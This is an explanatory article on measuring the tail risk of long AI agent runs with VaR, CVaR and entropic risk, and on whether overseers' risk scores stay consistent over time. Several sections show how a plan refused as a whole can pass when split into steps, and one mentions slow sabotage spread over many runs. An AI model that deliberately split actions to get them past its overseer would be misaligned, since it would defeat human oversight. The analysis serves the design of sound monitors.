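# Scoring the tail risk of long sequences of AI agent actions consistently over time

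## Rare, severe losses over thousands of agent actions, and how to measure them

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses tools to run code, edit files, call other services and send messages. On a long task it may take thousands of actions. Nearly all are harmless, but a few could do serious damage, such as deleting a customer database or sending passwords to a stranger. Tail risk is the risk of such rare, severe losses, which lie at the far end of the distribution of possible losses. Banks and insurers have used measures of tail risk for decades. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards or costs, have since adapted these measures to sequences of decisions.

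Agents are awkward to score because they act in sequence. At every action, an overseer must decide again whether the remaining risk, added to any harm already done, is acceptable. An overseer who calculates the score afresh each time can reject a plan as a whole and then accept every step of it.

### Runs, steps and overseers

A run is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and observations on one task, and a step is one action with its result. Research papers mostly call a run a trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) defines a trajectory as all the states, actions and costs of a single episode.

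Engineers sometimes use "run" more narrowly. In Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026), it means one stretch of work, in which an event wakes the agent and the agent does its task, saves what happened and goes back to sleep. This cycle repeats indefinitely. A slow project or a slow act of sabotage can extend over many such runs, so anyone adding up the risk must first choose a boundary, such as an account, a session or a time window.

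The overseer is the program or person that scores each action an agent proposes during a run and can allow it, block it or escalate it to a human. In *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI argues for automated overseers that track an agent's behaviour in real time. It wants the strictest checks where the stakes are high, where nobody can undo the action, and where the agent can freely choose its tools or has a memory that lasts across sessions. It concedes that such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

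Overseers differ in how much of an agent's run they can see. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. But it could not reliably link separate requests into sessions for agents that customers had built on Anthropic's public interface, so it had to judge each tool call in isolation. An overseer who cannot link requests cannot score a run as a whole.

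Most unattended work is still short. In the same study, the median turn of Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports an average of about ten actions per user prompt, and sometimes over a hundred, but it leaves out non-interactive use, which presumably includes many of the long runs. Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, reported in April 2026 that its K2.6 model had made more than 4,000 tool calls in 12 hours of continuous work, writing and tuning the code for running a small language model. This was a showcase and hardly typical, but no person could sensibly approve each call at that rate, which is about one every 11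 seconds.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record by the evaluation group METR, reports the much-quoted "time horizons" of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR warns that this measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

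### Why small chances add up

Suppose each action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in n actions is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 0.1% over ten actions and 39% over 5,000. An overseer that blocks only actions with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would let all 5,000 through. To keep the chance of disaster over the whole run to 1%, it would have to limit the chance for each action to about 1 in 500,000.

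Real runs probably violate the independence assumption. If one hidden flaw, such as a misread instruction, makes either every action disastrous or none, the chance of a disaster during the whole run may be no higher than the 1 in 10,000 for a single action, whereas if no two disasters ever occur in the same run, it is 50%. We can't tell from the figure for one action where a run lies between these limits, which is a reason to look at more than one action at a time.

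Averages can also hide rare, severe actions. In the autonomy study, Claude rated nearly a million tool calls for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. The vast majority scored low, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate a run of 5,000 actions would contain 40 irreversible ones. Averaging the scores within a run hides even more, since one action rated 10 among 4,999 rated 1 gives a mean of 1.002. Anthropic cautions that its averages can obscure the riskiest deployments. It also found that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where runs are likely to be long. It suggests this is likely in part because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

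### Four measures on one table

Loss is the harm of a run as a number, with larger meaning worse. Take an agent that tidies a company's cloud storage, and suppose its run can end in four ways:

| Outcome | Loss (thousands of dollars) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0 | 90% |
| Staff restore files from backup | 10 | 6% |
| A service is down for a day | 100 | 3% |
| Customer data is gone for good | 1,000 | 1% |

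The expected loss is 0.06 × 10 + 0.03 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 13.6.

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that the run exceeds with probability at most α. The tail share α is the fraction of worst outcomes that a tail measure takes into account, 5% unless stated otherwise. For a loss L,

VaR(L) = the smallest z for which P(L > z) ≤ α

The run exceeds 0 with probability 10%, which is too often, and exceeds 10 with probability 4%. So the VaR is 10.

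Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which some authors call expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes. The worst 5% here consists of the 1% at 1,000, the 3% at 100 and one further percentage point at 10, so the CVaR is (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.03 × 100 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = 262. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, write CVaR as an optimisation over z. They count rewards; for losses the formula becomes

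CVaR(L) = the minimum over z of z + (1/α) E[max(L − z, 0)]

On the table the minimum falls at z = 10, the VaR, and again gives 262.

Entropic risk has no tail share. It weights every outcome by an exponential of its loss:

Entropic risk(L) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)]

A larger γ means more aversion to large losses. In the table, the score is 20.7 with γ = 0.001, 540 with γ = 0.01, and 954 with γ = 0.1. The score approaches the expected loss of 13.6 as γ shrinks towards zero, and the worst case of 1,000 as γ grows. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of γ, and a value of γ is meaningful only for a given unit of loss.

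The measures differ most when the disaster gets worse. Suppose the lost customer data costs ten times as much, with the same 1% probability:

| Measure | Worst loss 1,000 | Worst loss 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 13.6 | 103.6 |
| VaR, α = 5% | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 262 | 2,062 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 0.001 | 20.7 | 5,399 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 0.01 | 540 | 9,539 |

VaR does not change, because nothing beyond the 5% mark affects it. That nearly disqualifies it for an overseer whose main worry is a 1% catastrophe.

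### Coherence

In 1999 the mathematician Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for a sensible risk measure, and a measure that meets all four is coherent. In the form that Coache and Jaimungal give them, for a measure ρ applied to losses, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one loss is at most as large as another in every outcome, its score is no higher.
- Cash additivity: adding a certain loss m raises the score by exactly m, so ρ(L + m) = ρ(L) + m.
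- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- Subadditivity: the score of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate scores, ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).

Expected loss and CVaR meet all four. VaR fails subadditivity, so adding the scores of separate agent actions can understate their combined risk. For example, if two independent actions each have a 4% chance of losing 100, the VaR of each is 0, because 4% is below the 5% threshold. The chance of at least one loss is 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is 100, but an overseer that added the separate scores would get 0. CVaR is 80 for each action and about 103 for the pair, so adding the separate scores gives 160, which overstates the combined risk.

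Entropic risk meets the first two conditions and fails the others. With γ = 0.001, doubling every loss in the storage table more than triples the score, from 20.7 to 69.3. Doubling a loss is the same as adding it to itself, so this also breaks subadditivity. This is not necessarily a fault, because, as Coache and Jaimungal point out, risk may grow more than proportionally with size, which coherent measures cannot express. They work with the wider class of convex measures, which includes entropic risk. These measures must satisfy monotonicity and cash additivity, but otherwise need only score a blend of two losses no higher than the same blend of their scores.

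### Rescoring during the run

So far, each measure has been computed once, before the run starts. Conditional risk is the same measure recomputed at a later step, using what the overseer knows by then. Suppose that halfway through the storage job the overseer learns whether the agent has opened the production database, which happens in 10% of runs. All losses of 100 and 1,000 occur in those runs, along with a third of the losses of 10. If the agent has opened the database, losses of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 now have probabilities of 40%, 20%, 30% and 10%, and the CVaR rises from 262 to 1,000. If it has not, the only remaining risk is a 4.4% chance of losing 10, and the CVaR falls to 8.9.

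Partway through a sequence, the overseer knows how much harm has already been done, so if the measure is cash-additive, the overseer can add that amount to the score of future losses. Coache and Jaimungal interpret a conditional score as the certain loss one would accept at that moment in place of the uncertain losses ahead.

The new expected losses, 132 in the bad case and 0.44 in the good one, average to the old figure of 13.6 when weighted by their probabilities of 10% and 90%. The two new CVaR figures, weighted the same way, average to 108, far below the old figure of 262. Hau and colleagues note that most static measures, which are applied once to the total loss of a run, lack this property of the expectation. A separate property, time consistency, requires only that earlier and later scores agree on which of two plans is riskier.

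### Losses that end the run and losses that add up

The 39% example assumed a disaster after which nothing further counts. Such a run-ending loss has some fixed size C and happens once or not at all. If its probability over the whole run is p, then

CVaR = C × min(1, p/α)

With C = 1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance per action, the CVaR reaches 1,000 at the 513th action, where p passes 5%, and stays there. Runs of 513 and 5,000 actions therefore get the same score, although the longer run is nearly eight times as likely to end in disaster. To tell these runs apart, an overseer needs a smaller α or must look at p itself.

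Additive losses are harms that accumulate while the agent carries on, such as wrong invoices, wasted computing time or small leaks of personal data. The run's total loss is the sum of the losses at each step. If the agent takes the same 5,000 actions, with the same chance of a loss per action, but continues after each loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 500, compared with 393 when the first loss ends the run. There is a 9% chance of two or more losses, and the CVaR is about 2,330.

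Irreversible harms can still accumulate. Partnership on AI lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, yet an agent can send a hundred bad emails, each adding to the total harm. Irreversibility therefore doesn't determine whether the risk is accumulated harm or a single catastrophe. Mathematical work on sequential risk usually assumes that losses add up, as Coache and Jaimungal do, whereas the worst fears about agents mostly concern a single catastrophe. A result proved for one case may not hold for the other.

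### Five ways to score a run

An overseer can apply a static measure such as CVaR once to the total loss of the run, and hold every later decision to that standard. It can compute a recursive score backwards from the last step, applying a one-step risk measure to the next step's score each time. It can apply entropic risk with a fixed γ to the whole run and, at each step, to the rest of it. It can keep a shared risk budget and, before each action, deduct a reserve, an upper estimate of the loss that action could cause. Or it can give the whole history of the run to a monitor, usually another language model, which judges the combined effect of the actions.

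## How a risk score can contradict itself over time, and why a divided plan benefits

An overseer that rescores a run at every step judges the same plan many times, and its judgments can conflict even when nothing unexpected happens. CVaR can produce this conflict in a plan with only two steps.

Suppose an agent has to replace a damaged data table. It first searches the company's servers for a usable copy. The search costs nothing and leads with equal chance to one of two states (losses are in thousands of dollars):

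- In state A the agent finds a copy and writes it over the damaged table. This goes wrong with probability 1%, for a loss of 10, and otherwise costs nothing.
- In state B the agent finds no copy and buys the data again for 2.

The overseer uses CVaR with α = 5% and accepts a score of at most 2.5.

| Time of scoring | Worst 5% of outcomes | CVaR | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5% at 10, 4.5% at 2 | (0.005 × 10 + 0.045 × 2) / 0.05 = 2.8 | Refuse |
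| After the search, in A | 1% at 10, 4% at 0 | (0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = 2 | Accept |
| After the search, in B | 5% at 2 | 2 | Accept |

The overseer refuses the plan as a whole, but once the agent has searched, the overseer will accept the rest of the plan, whatever the agent finds. The agent therefore only needs permission to search. An overseer that judges the search separately will grant it, since searching does no harm, and so approves the plan in two pieces. The agent need not intend this, because agents ordinarily propose one action at a time.

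The scores differ because the worst 5% includes different outcomes alongside the disaster. In state A, harmless outcomes make up four-fifths of that 5% and dilute the loss of 10. In the score computed at the start, losses of 2 from state B replace those harmless outcomes.

Suppose a repair firm offers to do the whole job for 2.1. A guaranteed loss has the same score at every step, so at the start the overseer prefers the firm, which scores 2.1, to the agent's plan, which scores 2.8. After the search, the agent's plan scores 2 in both A and B, so the overseer prefers it to the firm. A trader could exploit this by charging 0.05 for the switch to the firm and 0.05 for the switch back. The overseer would agree to both trades and end up with its original plan, 0.1 poorer.

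### Time consistency

Let ρₜ(X) be the score at step t of a plan whose total loss is X, given what the overseer knows at that step. A risk measure is time-consistent if, for any two plans X and Y and any later step s,

if ρₛ(X) ≤ ρₛ(Y) in every state possible at step s, then ρₜ(X) ≤ ρₜ(Y).

*Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) defines it this way for sequences of costs, provided the two plans cost the same up to step s. Mathematicians often call the property strong time consistency, to distinguish it from weaker versions. Expected loss has it, because today's expectation is the average of tomorrow's expectations. Under CVaR, the agent's plan scores lower than the repair firm in both later states but higher at the start, so CVaR lacks the property.

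For convex measures, Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, show that time consistency is equivalent to a recursive rule:

ρₜ(X) = ρₜ(ρₛ(X))

Under this rule, a plan's score today equals today's score of its later score. By step s the overseer knows the number ρₛ(X), so a plan whose loss equals that number has the same score as X at step s in every state. If the measure is time-consistent, the two plans must also have the same score today. Conversely, if the rule holds and X has a lower score than another plan at step s in every state, then X also has the lower score today, by monotonicity.

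For the data table, the later score is 2 in both states, so the rule gives a CVaR of 2. An overseer using this recursive CVaR accepts the plan from the beginning. This removes the contradiction, but only by adopting the lenient verdict, and the definition of time consistency does not determine whether that verdict is the right one.

The idea is older than risk measures. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera, 2016) traces it to Koopmans's 1960 work on preferences that persist over time. Artzner and his co-authors first proposed the coherence conditions for a single period and later extended them to several. In *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007) point out that a supervisor may audit an investment partway through, even if its owner can no longer change it. Information that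 arrives along the way therefore matters to the initial score.

Given a technical continuity condition, every coherent measure is the worst expected loss over some set of alternative probabilities. Artzner and colleagues call these test probabilities and prove that time consistency requires the set to be stable. A set is stable if following one member up to some step, and another from then on, always gives probabilities that are also in the set. For CVaR at α = 5%, the set contains all probabilities that make no outcome more than 20 times as likely as it really is. Making a bad first step 20 times as likely, and then a bad second step 20 times as likely, makes the combination 400 times as likely. That is outside the set, so CVaR is not time consistent.

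### Weaker tests for an overseer that only accepts or refuses

Strong time consistency concerns the ranking of every pair of plans. An overseer that merely accepts or refuses needs less than that. With a fixed limit c, it can ask for two properties:

- Acceptance consistency: if ρₛ(X) ≤ c in every state possible at step s, then ρₜ(X) ≤ c.
- Rejection consistency: if ρₛ(X) > c in every state possible at step s, then ρₜ(X) > c.

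The data-table plan violates acceptance consistency because it scores 2 in both later states, below the limit of 2.5, but 2.8 at the start, above it. Whenever a measure lacks this property, there is some plan that the overseer will refuse as a whole but accept in every continuation.

Acciaio and Penner credit Artzner's group with the acceptance form. Weber (2003) proposed the two forms as a pair in *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency*. Bielecki and colleagues call these properties weak acceptance and weak rejection consistency, while Acciaio and Penner use the names without "weak" for a stricter pair. Most papers set the limit at zero, but this makes no difference for a cash-additive measure, since subtracting c from every loss turns a limit of c into a limit of zero.

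Weber studied measures that depend only on the probabilities of the losses, and related the two properties to mixtures. If an overseer accepts each of two gambles, it should accept a coin toss that decides between them, and if it refuses both, it should refuse the coin toss. The search for a copy is such a coin toss. Weber then proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a measure with both properties must accept or refuse by a rule of the form

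accept if E[ℓ(L)] ≤ k

where ℓ is some function that never falls as the loss grows, and k is a threshold. It is easy to see why such a rule is consistent. The expectation today is an average of the expectations in the later states, so if all of those are below k, or all above it, today's is too. The theorem adds that there is essentially no other way to get both properties.

VaR fits the pattern, with k = α and an ℓ that equals 1 when the loss exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. Bielecki and colleagues confirm that VaR passes both weak tests and fails the strong one. For example, suppose two plans each lead to A or B with equal chance and lose nothing in B. In A, the first plan loses 10 with probability 8% and the second loses 10 for certain. With α = 5%, both plans have a VaR of 10 in A and 0 in B. But at the start, the first plan scores 0 because its chance of any loss is only 4%, while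 the second scores 10.

VaR does better than CVaR on the weak tests, even though it doesn't reflect how large a rare loss is. An overseer therefore needs other criteria besides these tests when choosing a measure.

### Why CVaR turns lenient and never strict in every state at once

CVaR fails acceptance consistency but passes rejection consistency, provided that α stays fixed. The proof uses the formula for CVaR as a minimum over z. Because CVaR is the minimum, any particular z gives an upper bound in each later state:

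CVaR in the state ≤ z + (1/α) E[max(L − z, 0), given the state]

Average both sides over the later states, weighted by their probabilities. The right-hand side becomes z + (1/α) E[max(L − z, 0)], computed at the start. Now choose the z that makes this as small as possible, and it equals the CVaR at the start. Hence

average of the later CVaRs ≤ CVaR at the start

If every later score is above the limit, so is their average, and so is the starting score, which is never below that average. An overseer with a fixed limit therefore never accepts a plan that it is bound to refuse later. It can only contradict itself by refusing a plan at the start that it is bound to accept later, as with the data table, where the later scores average 2 and the starting score is 2.8.

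The proof also shows that the gap arises because the overseer must use one value of z for all the states at the start, but can later use the best z for the state it is in. For the data table, the best values are 0 in A and 2 in B. The best single value at the start is 2, which leaves the figure for B at 2 but raises the figure for A from 2 to 3.6, so the average is 2.8.

Bielecki and colleagues prove the same inequality from the test probabilities. They call it submartingale time consistency because they work with gains, while this formula uses losses. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures* (2023) shows that risk measures built from distortion functions, which reweight outcomes by how bad they are relative to the others, also satisfy the inequality but fail acceptance consistency. The problem is therefore not limited to CVaR.

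If no loss is negative, the gain from this reversal is limited, because a plan's CVaR at the start is at most twice its highest CVaR in any later state. Suppose the CVaR is at most c in every later state. In each state the VaR, v, is the best z, so the formula gives v + (1/α) E[max(L − v, 0)] ≤ c. It follows that v is at most c and that the expected excess of the loss over c is at most αc. The bound on the excess also holds on average over the states, so putting z = c into the formula at the start gives a CVaR of at most c + c = 2c. An overseer that counts the total loss of the run, and considers the whole remaining plan each time, can therefore be led to accept a plan it first refused only if the original score was at most twice its limit. Plans can come close to that bound. For example, if B occurs with probability 5% and costs 2, and A carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 10,000, both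 states score 2 and the start scores 3.9.

All this assumes that α stays the same. If the overseer tightens α from 5% to 1% partway through, the score for a 1% chance of losing 10 rises from 2 to 10 even though no new information has arrived, and an accepted plan becomes unacceptable in every state. Acciaio and Penner report that CVaR fails even the weak tests when its level may vary over time. A different way of adjusting the tail share, called the running risk level, can keep the overseer consistent with its first score.

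### Bad news and real contradictions

It is often reasonable for an overseer to change its verdict during a run. In the storage job, an overseer with a limit of 300 accepts the plan at the start, when the CVaR is 262, and stops the one run in ten in which the agent opens the production database. It stops that run because it has learned something bad, and it would have let the job continue if the agent had not opened the database. The overseer of the data table changes its verdict whatever it learns, so new information can't explain the change.

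The score contradicts itself if the overseer could have predicted the new verdict with certainty at the start. If the new verdict depends on what happened in the meantime, it may have changed only because the overseer learned something new.

Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea describe an agent that makes two moves, each up or down, and minimises the CVaR of its final cost, which is the average cost over the worst 10% of outcomes. At the start, the best plan is to move up and then down, which scores −0.7 (a negative cost is a gain), while moving up twice scores 0. But in one of the states the agent can reach after the first move, moving down scores 2 and moving up scores 0, so the agent abandons its plan. The score changes because, at the start, the cost of 2 has a probability of only 1% and makes up a tenth of the tail, with gains of 1 making up the rest, but once the agent is in that state, the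 cost of 2 makes up the whole tail.

Arriving in that state is bad news, but the plan already specified what to do there, so the arrival gives no reason to do something else. Coache and colleagues rightly treat this as time inconsistency. The later choice is the more cautious one, the opposite of what happened with the data table. This doesn't contradict the proof above, which concerns a fixed limit and a verdict that changes in every state. When an agent or overseer is choosing between plans, the ranking under CVaR can shift toward either the more cautious plan or the less cautious one.

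The cautious kind of reversal can also do harm, because the overseer stops agents halfway through jobs it approved, and a half-finished database migration can be worse than either finishing or never starting. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) make the general point that, in reinforcement learning, a program applying the same fixed risk measure afresh at each step ends up with behaviour optimal for neither the static measure nor the recursive one.

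### Three faults that let a divided plan through

Reversal over time is only one way a plan can pass when it is split into pieces. People easily confuse it with two others, lack of memory and insensitivity to small probabilities, and fixing one may not help with the others.

An overseer without memory leaves out of its score what the agent has already done. Suppose a run has 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of a disaster that costs 1,000 and ends the run. The overseer scores risk by expected loss, which is fully time-consistent, and its limit is 50. If the agent presents the whole run, the expected loss is 634 and the overseer refuses. If the agent presents five actions at a time, each batch has an expected loss of 49 and the overseer accepts all twenty. It never reverses a verdict, but it also never scores the whole run.

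For losses that add up, the overseer can fix this by adding the harm already done to each new score. That doesn't help here, because the harm done is zero until the disaster happens. The overseer would have to track the risks the agent has already taken and survived, which is the purpose of a shared risk budget.

If an overseer accepts every batch of five actions that carries a 4.9% chance of disaster, 63% of 100-action runs will end in disaster. An overseer that cares about that figure has to judge its rule over the whole run and fix in advance how much risk a run may use up. It may then have to refuse the last five actions after 95 safe ones, even though it would accept the same five from a fresh agent. One can object that the risks already survived don't change the 4.9%, so the overseer seems to have no reason to refuse. That is hard to fault as a judgement about the last batch alone,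 but it doesn't address the risk of applying the same rule to every batch.

VaR itself ignores losses whose probability is small enough. At the 5% level, it gives an action with a 1% chance of disaster a score of 0, however large the disaster. Remembering past scores doesn't fix this, because the scores of a hundred such actions still add up to 0.

Nor is time consistency. Because ordinary VaR lacks the strong property, Boda and Filar in 2006, and Cheridito and Stadje in 2009, constructed a version that has it, as Bielecki and colleagues recount. The construction works backwards through the run, each time taking the VaR of the next step's score. Applied to the same 100 actions with α = 5%, it goes as follows:

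1. Before the last action, the loss is 1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. Since 1% is below 5%, the score is 0.
2. Before the second-last action, there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 99% chance of reaching a position with a score of 0. The score is again 0.
3. The same calculation applies at every earlier action, so the score at the start is 0.

If each action has a 1% chance of causing disaster, the chance of disaster over 100 actions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Ordinary VaR, applied once to the whole run, reflects this risk. Its score is 1,000 for any run of six or more actions, because the chance of disaster is then above 5%. The time-consistent version gives no warning in this example, even for 10,000 actions, when disaster is almost certain.

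The recursive VaR accepts everything here, so it never refuses a whole plan and then accepts its parts. An overseer that tested the score only for contradictions would find no fault with it.

CVaR does not have this problem, since at α = 5% a 1% chance of losing 1,000 scores 200. But recursive CVaR has a milder weakness, which Moghimi and Ku trace to ties. Suppose a run is equally likely to reach a state where the agent loses 10 for certain or a state where it can choose between losing nothing and losing 5. The worst 5% of outcomes are losses of 10 whichever it chooses, so both plans score 10 and count as optimal at the start, even though losing 5 is worse once the agent reaches that choice. The definition of time consistency permits this because it only requires that a plan that is better later not be worse now. Moghimi and Ku therefore distinguish the consistency of a measure from the consistency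 of the plans it recommends. A consistent measure guarantees consistent plans only if the best plan is unique.

Their remedy is to put some weight on the plain expected loss. With 90% of the weight on CVaR and 10% on expected loss, the plan that loses nothing in the second state scores 9.5 and the plan that loses 5 scores 9.75, which breaks the tie.

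## Scoring the whole run once and holding to that standard

The overseer of the data table refused the plan at 2.8 and then accepted the rest of it at 2, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2.8 is the average loss in the worst 5% of all runs, while the 2 is the average loss in the worst 5% of the runs that reach state A. An overseer that cares about the worst 5% of all runs can keep applying that standard after the search, and then it has no reason to change its verdict. On this view, CVaR is inconsistent only if the overseer stops applying its original standard partway through the run.

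One argument for a static measure is that people want to limit the total harm a run has done by the time it ends. A manager can understand a rule such as "in the worst 5% of runs, the damage averages at most $300,000", and an auditor can compare it with a record of past runs. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, argue that static measures match how people understand risk in practice, whereas recursive ones are harder to interpret and often lead to excessive caution. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, attribute the difference to the assumption in recursive measures that the worst case can occur at every step, whereas static measures assume a limit on how much bad luck can occur over the whole run.

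### Commitment and its alternatives

The economist Robert Strotz analysed a similar problem in the 1950s for people whose preferences change over time. A naive planner makes the best plan by its current standard and drops it when that standard changes. A committed planner binds itself to its plan at the start, which economists call precommitment. A consistent planner cannot bind itself, so it predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan among those it will carry out.

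Suppose that in state A the agent can check the copy before writing it, and the check removes the risk but incurs a loss of 1. The plan's loss is then 1 in A and 2 in B, and its CVaR at the start is 2, under the limit of 2.5.

- A naive overseer permits the search. In state A it also permits an unchecked write, because that scores 2 when the overseer starts afresh.
- A committed overseer permits the search on condition that the agent checks any copy it finds.
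- A consistent planner foresees that it will not insist on the check later. It therefore refuses the search and has the agent buy the data at once for 2. Its tail score is no worse than the committed overseer's, but it pays 2 on average instead of 1.5.

A program is easier to bind to a commitment than a person is, because a developer can store the limit and the conditions where no later step can alter them. Deciding when the commitment should lapse is harder. If the first calculation assumed that backups exist and the agent finds none, the approved plan can't be carried out, and the overseer has to score the situation again. Commitment only makes sense for events that the first calculation allowed for, but an overseer that declares its model wrong too readily becomes naive again.

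### Carrying the harm done so far

To hold to its first standard, an overseer must remember something about the run. In 2011 Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed that for CVaR one extra number is enough. Their method, which Muni and colleagues set out, starts from the formula for CVaR as the minimum over z of z + (1/α) E[max(L − z, 0)]. For a fixed z, the agent's actions affect only the expectation, which is the average amount by which the total loss overruns z. We can therefore treat z as an allowance of harm, and proceed as follows:

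1. Choose a value of z and start the run with that allowance.
2. Subtract each loss from the allowance as it occurs, letting the allowance go below zero if necessary.
3. Working backwards from the end of the run, find the action with the smallest expected final overrun, for every state and every remaining allowance.
4. Add z to 1/α times the expected overrun of the resulting plan. Repeat for other values of z and keep the lowest result.

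Step 3 minimises an ordinary expectation, so the plan it produces for a given z is still the best one at every later step.

In the data-table example with an allowance of z = 2, an unchecked write in state A overruns the allowance by 8 with probability 1%, so its expected overrun is 0.08. The checked write and the purchase in B never overrun it, so the method chooses the check and gives a score of 2. Other allowances give worse scores, such as 21 for z = 0 and 10 for z = 10. If the agent later asks to skip the check, the overseer compares the expected overrun of 0.08 without the check to 0 with it, and refuses.

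The method also helps an overseer that has to amend plans during a run. Any fixed z gives an upper bound on CVaR, so as long as no amendment raises the expected overrun, the score of the whole run cannot rise above the figure the overseer accepted at the start.

### Carrying a running risk level

The overseer can instead remember how much of the tail it still has to look at. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler published this decomposition in 2016, and Hau and colleagues give a short proof of it. The worst 5% of runs pass through different states in different proportions. Let pₛ be the probability of state s and wₛ the fraction of the tail that lies in s. Then, for losses,

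CVaR at level α = the maximum over w of the sum over s of wₛ × (CVaR in s at level αₛ), where αₛ = α wₛ / pₛ

The weights sum to 1, and no αₛ may exceed 1. αₛ is the running risk level, the tail share an overseer must use in state s to stay consistent with the CVaR it fixed at the start.

For the original plan, with no check, the numbers are:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the state | 50% | 50% |
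| Part of the worst 5% that lies there | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Weight | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Running risk level | 1% | 9% |
| CVaR at that level | 10 | 2 |

In state A, the overseer must look at the worst 1% of outcomes, which gives a score of 10. In state B, it must look at the worst 9%, which gives a score of 2. The weighted average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which matches the score at the start.

An overseer with a limit of 3 would have accepted this plan at 2.8, which already counts the 10 in state A. The 10 alone is therefore not a reason to stop the agent, and the overseer should let it write the copy. The limit applies to the weighted average, and comparing each state's score with it would be a much stricter rule than the one the overseer adopted.

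The running risk level also keeps count of dangers that the agent has survived. Take a run of 500 actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs 1,000 and ends the run. If q is the probability of a disaster in the actions taken so far, then the running risk level after that many safe actions is

(α − q) / (1 − q)

The level starts at 5%, falls to 2.6% after 250 safe actions and to 0.14% before the last one. At 0.14%, the last action scores 72, whereas an overseer starting afresh at 5% would score it 2. Moghimi and Ku write that, in general, the agent becomes more cautious after a favourable stretch, and they concede that this may seem unintuitive. But the original standard requires it, because the runs that ended early in disaster already account for most of the 5%.

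### Evaluating a plan and choosing one

The running risk level depends on the plan, so it can mislead an overseer who uses it to change the plan. Suppose that in state A no check is possible, but a contractor offers to restore the table for a flat 9. At the running risk level of 1%, the contractor scores 9 and the unchecked write scores 10, so the contractor looks better. But choosing the contractor would make half of all runs lose 9 and raise the CVaR of the whole plan from 2.8 to 9. The 1% level was right only for the unchecked write. With the contractor, all of the worst 5% of runs lie in A, and the running risk level there is 10%. An overseer who carries an allowance of 2 avoids the mistake, because the contractor exceeds it by 7 and the unchecked write exceeds it by only 0.08 on average.

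In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a program to get round the problem, but Hau and colleagues proved in 2023 that it can fail. The program finds the best action in each state for every possible running risk level, and only then looks for the worst way to divide the tail among the states. Dividing the tail this way gives the right score for a fixed plan, but the program can go wrong when it uses the division to choose actions, however finely it spaces the risk levels. Several later papers built on the program, including work on planning the motion of automated vehicles.

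Their counterexample has a tail share of 50% and two equally likely states. In state 1, the agent can either do nothing or take a gamble that loses 50 with probability 40% and gains 100 otherwise. In state 2, it gains 10 whatever it does.

- If the agent gambles, the worst half of outcomes consists of a 20% chance of losing 50 and a 30% chance of gaining 10. The CVaR is (0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = 14.
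- If the agent does nothing, the worst half is state 1, where it loses nothing. The CVaR is 0.

The best achievable score is therefore 0, but the program reports −4, which is a gain. If the agent does nothing, the true worst case puts the whole tail in state 1, at a running risk level of 100%. At that level the program has the agent gamble, because the gamble gains 40 on average, so it never evaluates doing nothing in its true worst case. The worst division it finds puts 60% of the tail in state 1, where both options score 0, and 40% in state 2, where the agent gains 10. The program lets the agent choose after seeing how the tail is divided, but in reality the agent chooses first and the worst outcomes follow from that choice.

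A wrong score does not always lead to a wrong action, but Hau and colleagues also give an example where it does. One plan has a score of −50, meaning a gain of 50, but the program reports −100 and chooses an action whose true score is 0. Changing the payoffs can make this shortfall arbitrarily large. Methods that keep track of the accumulated loss avoid this problem. VaR also avoids it, because a similar decomposition does give the best plan for VaR.

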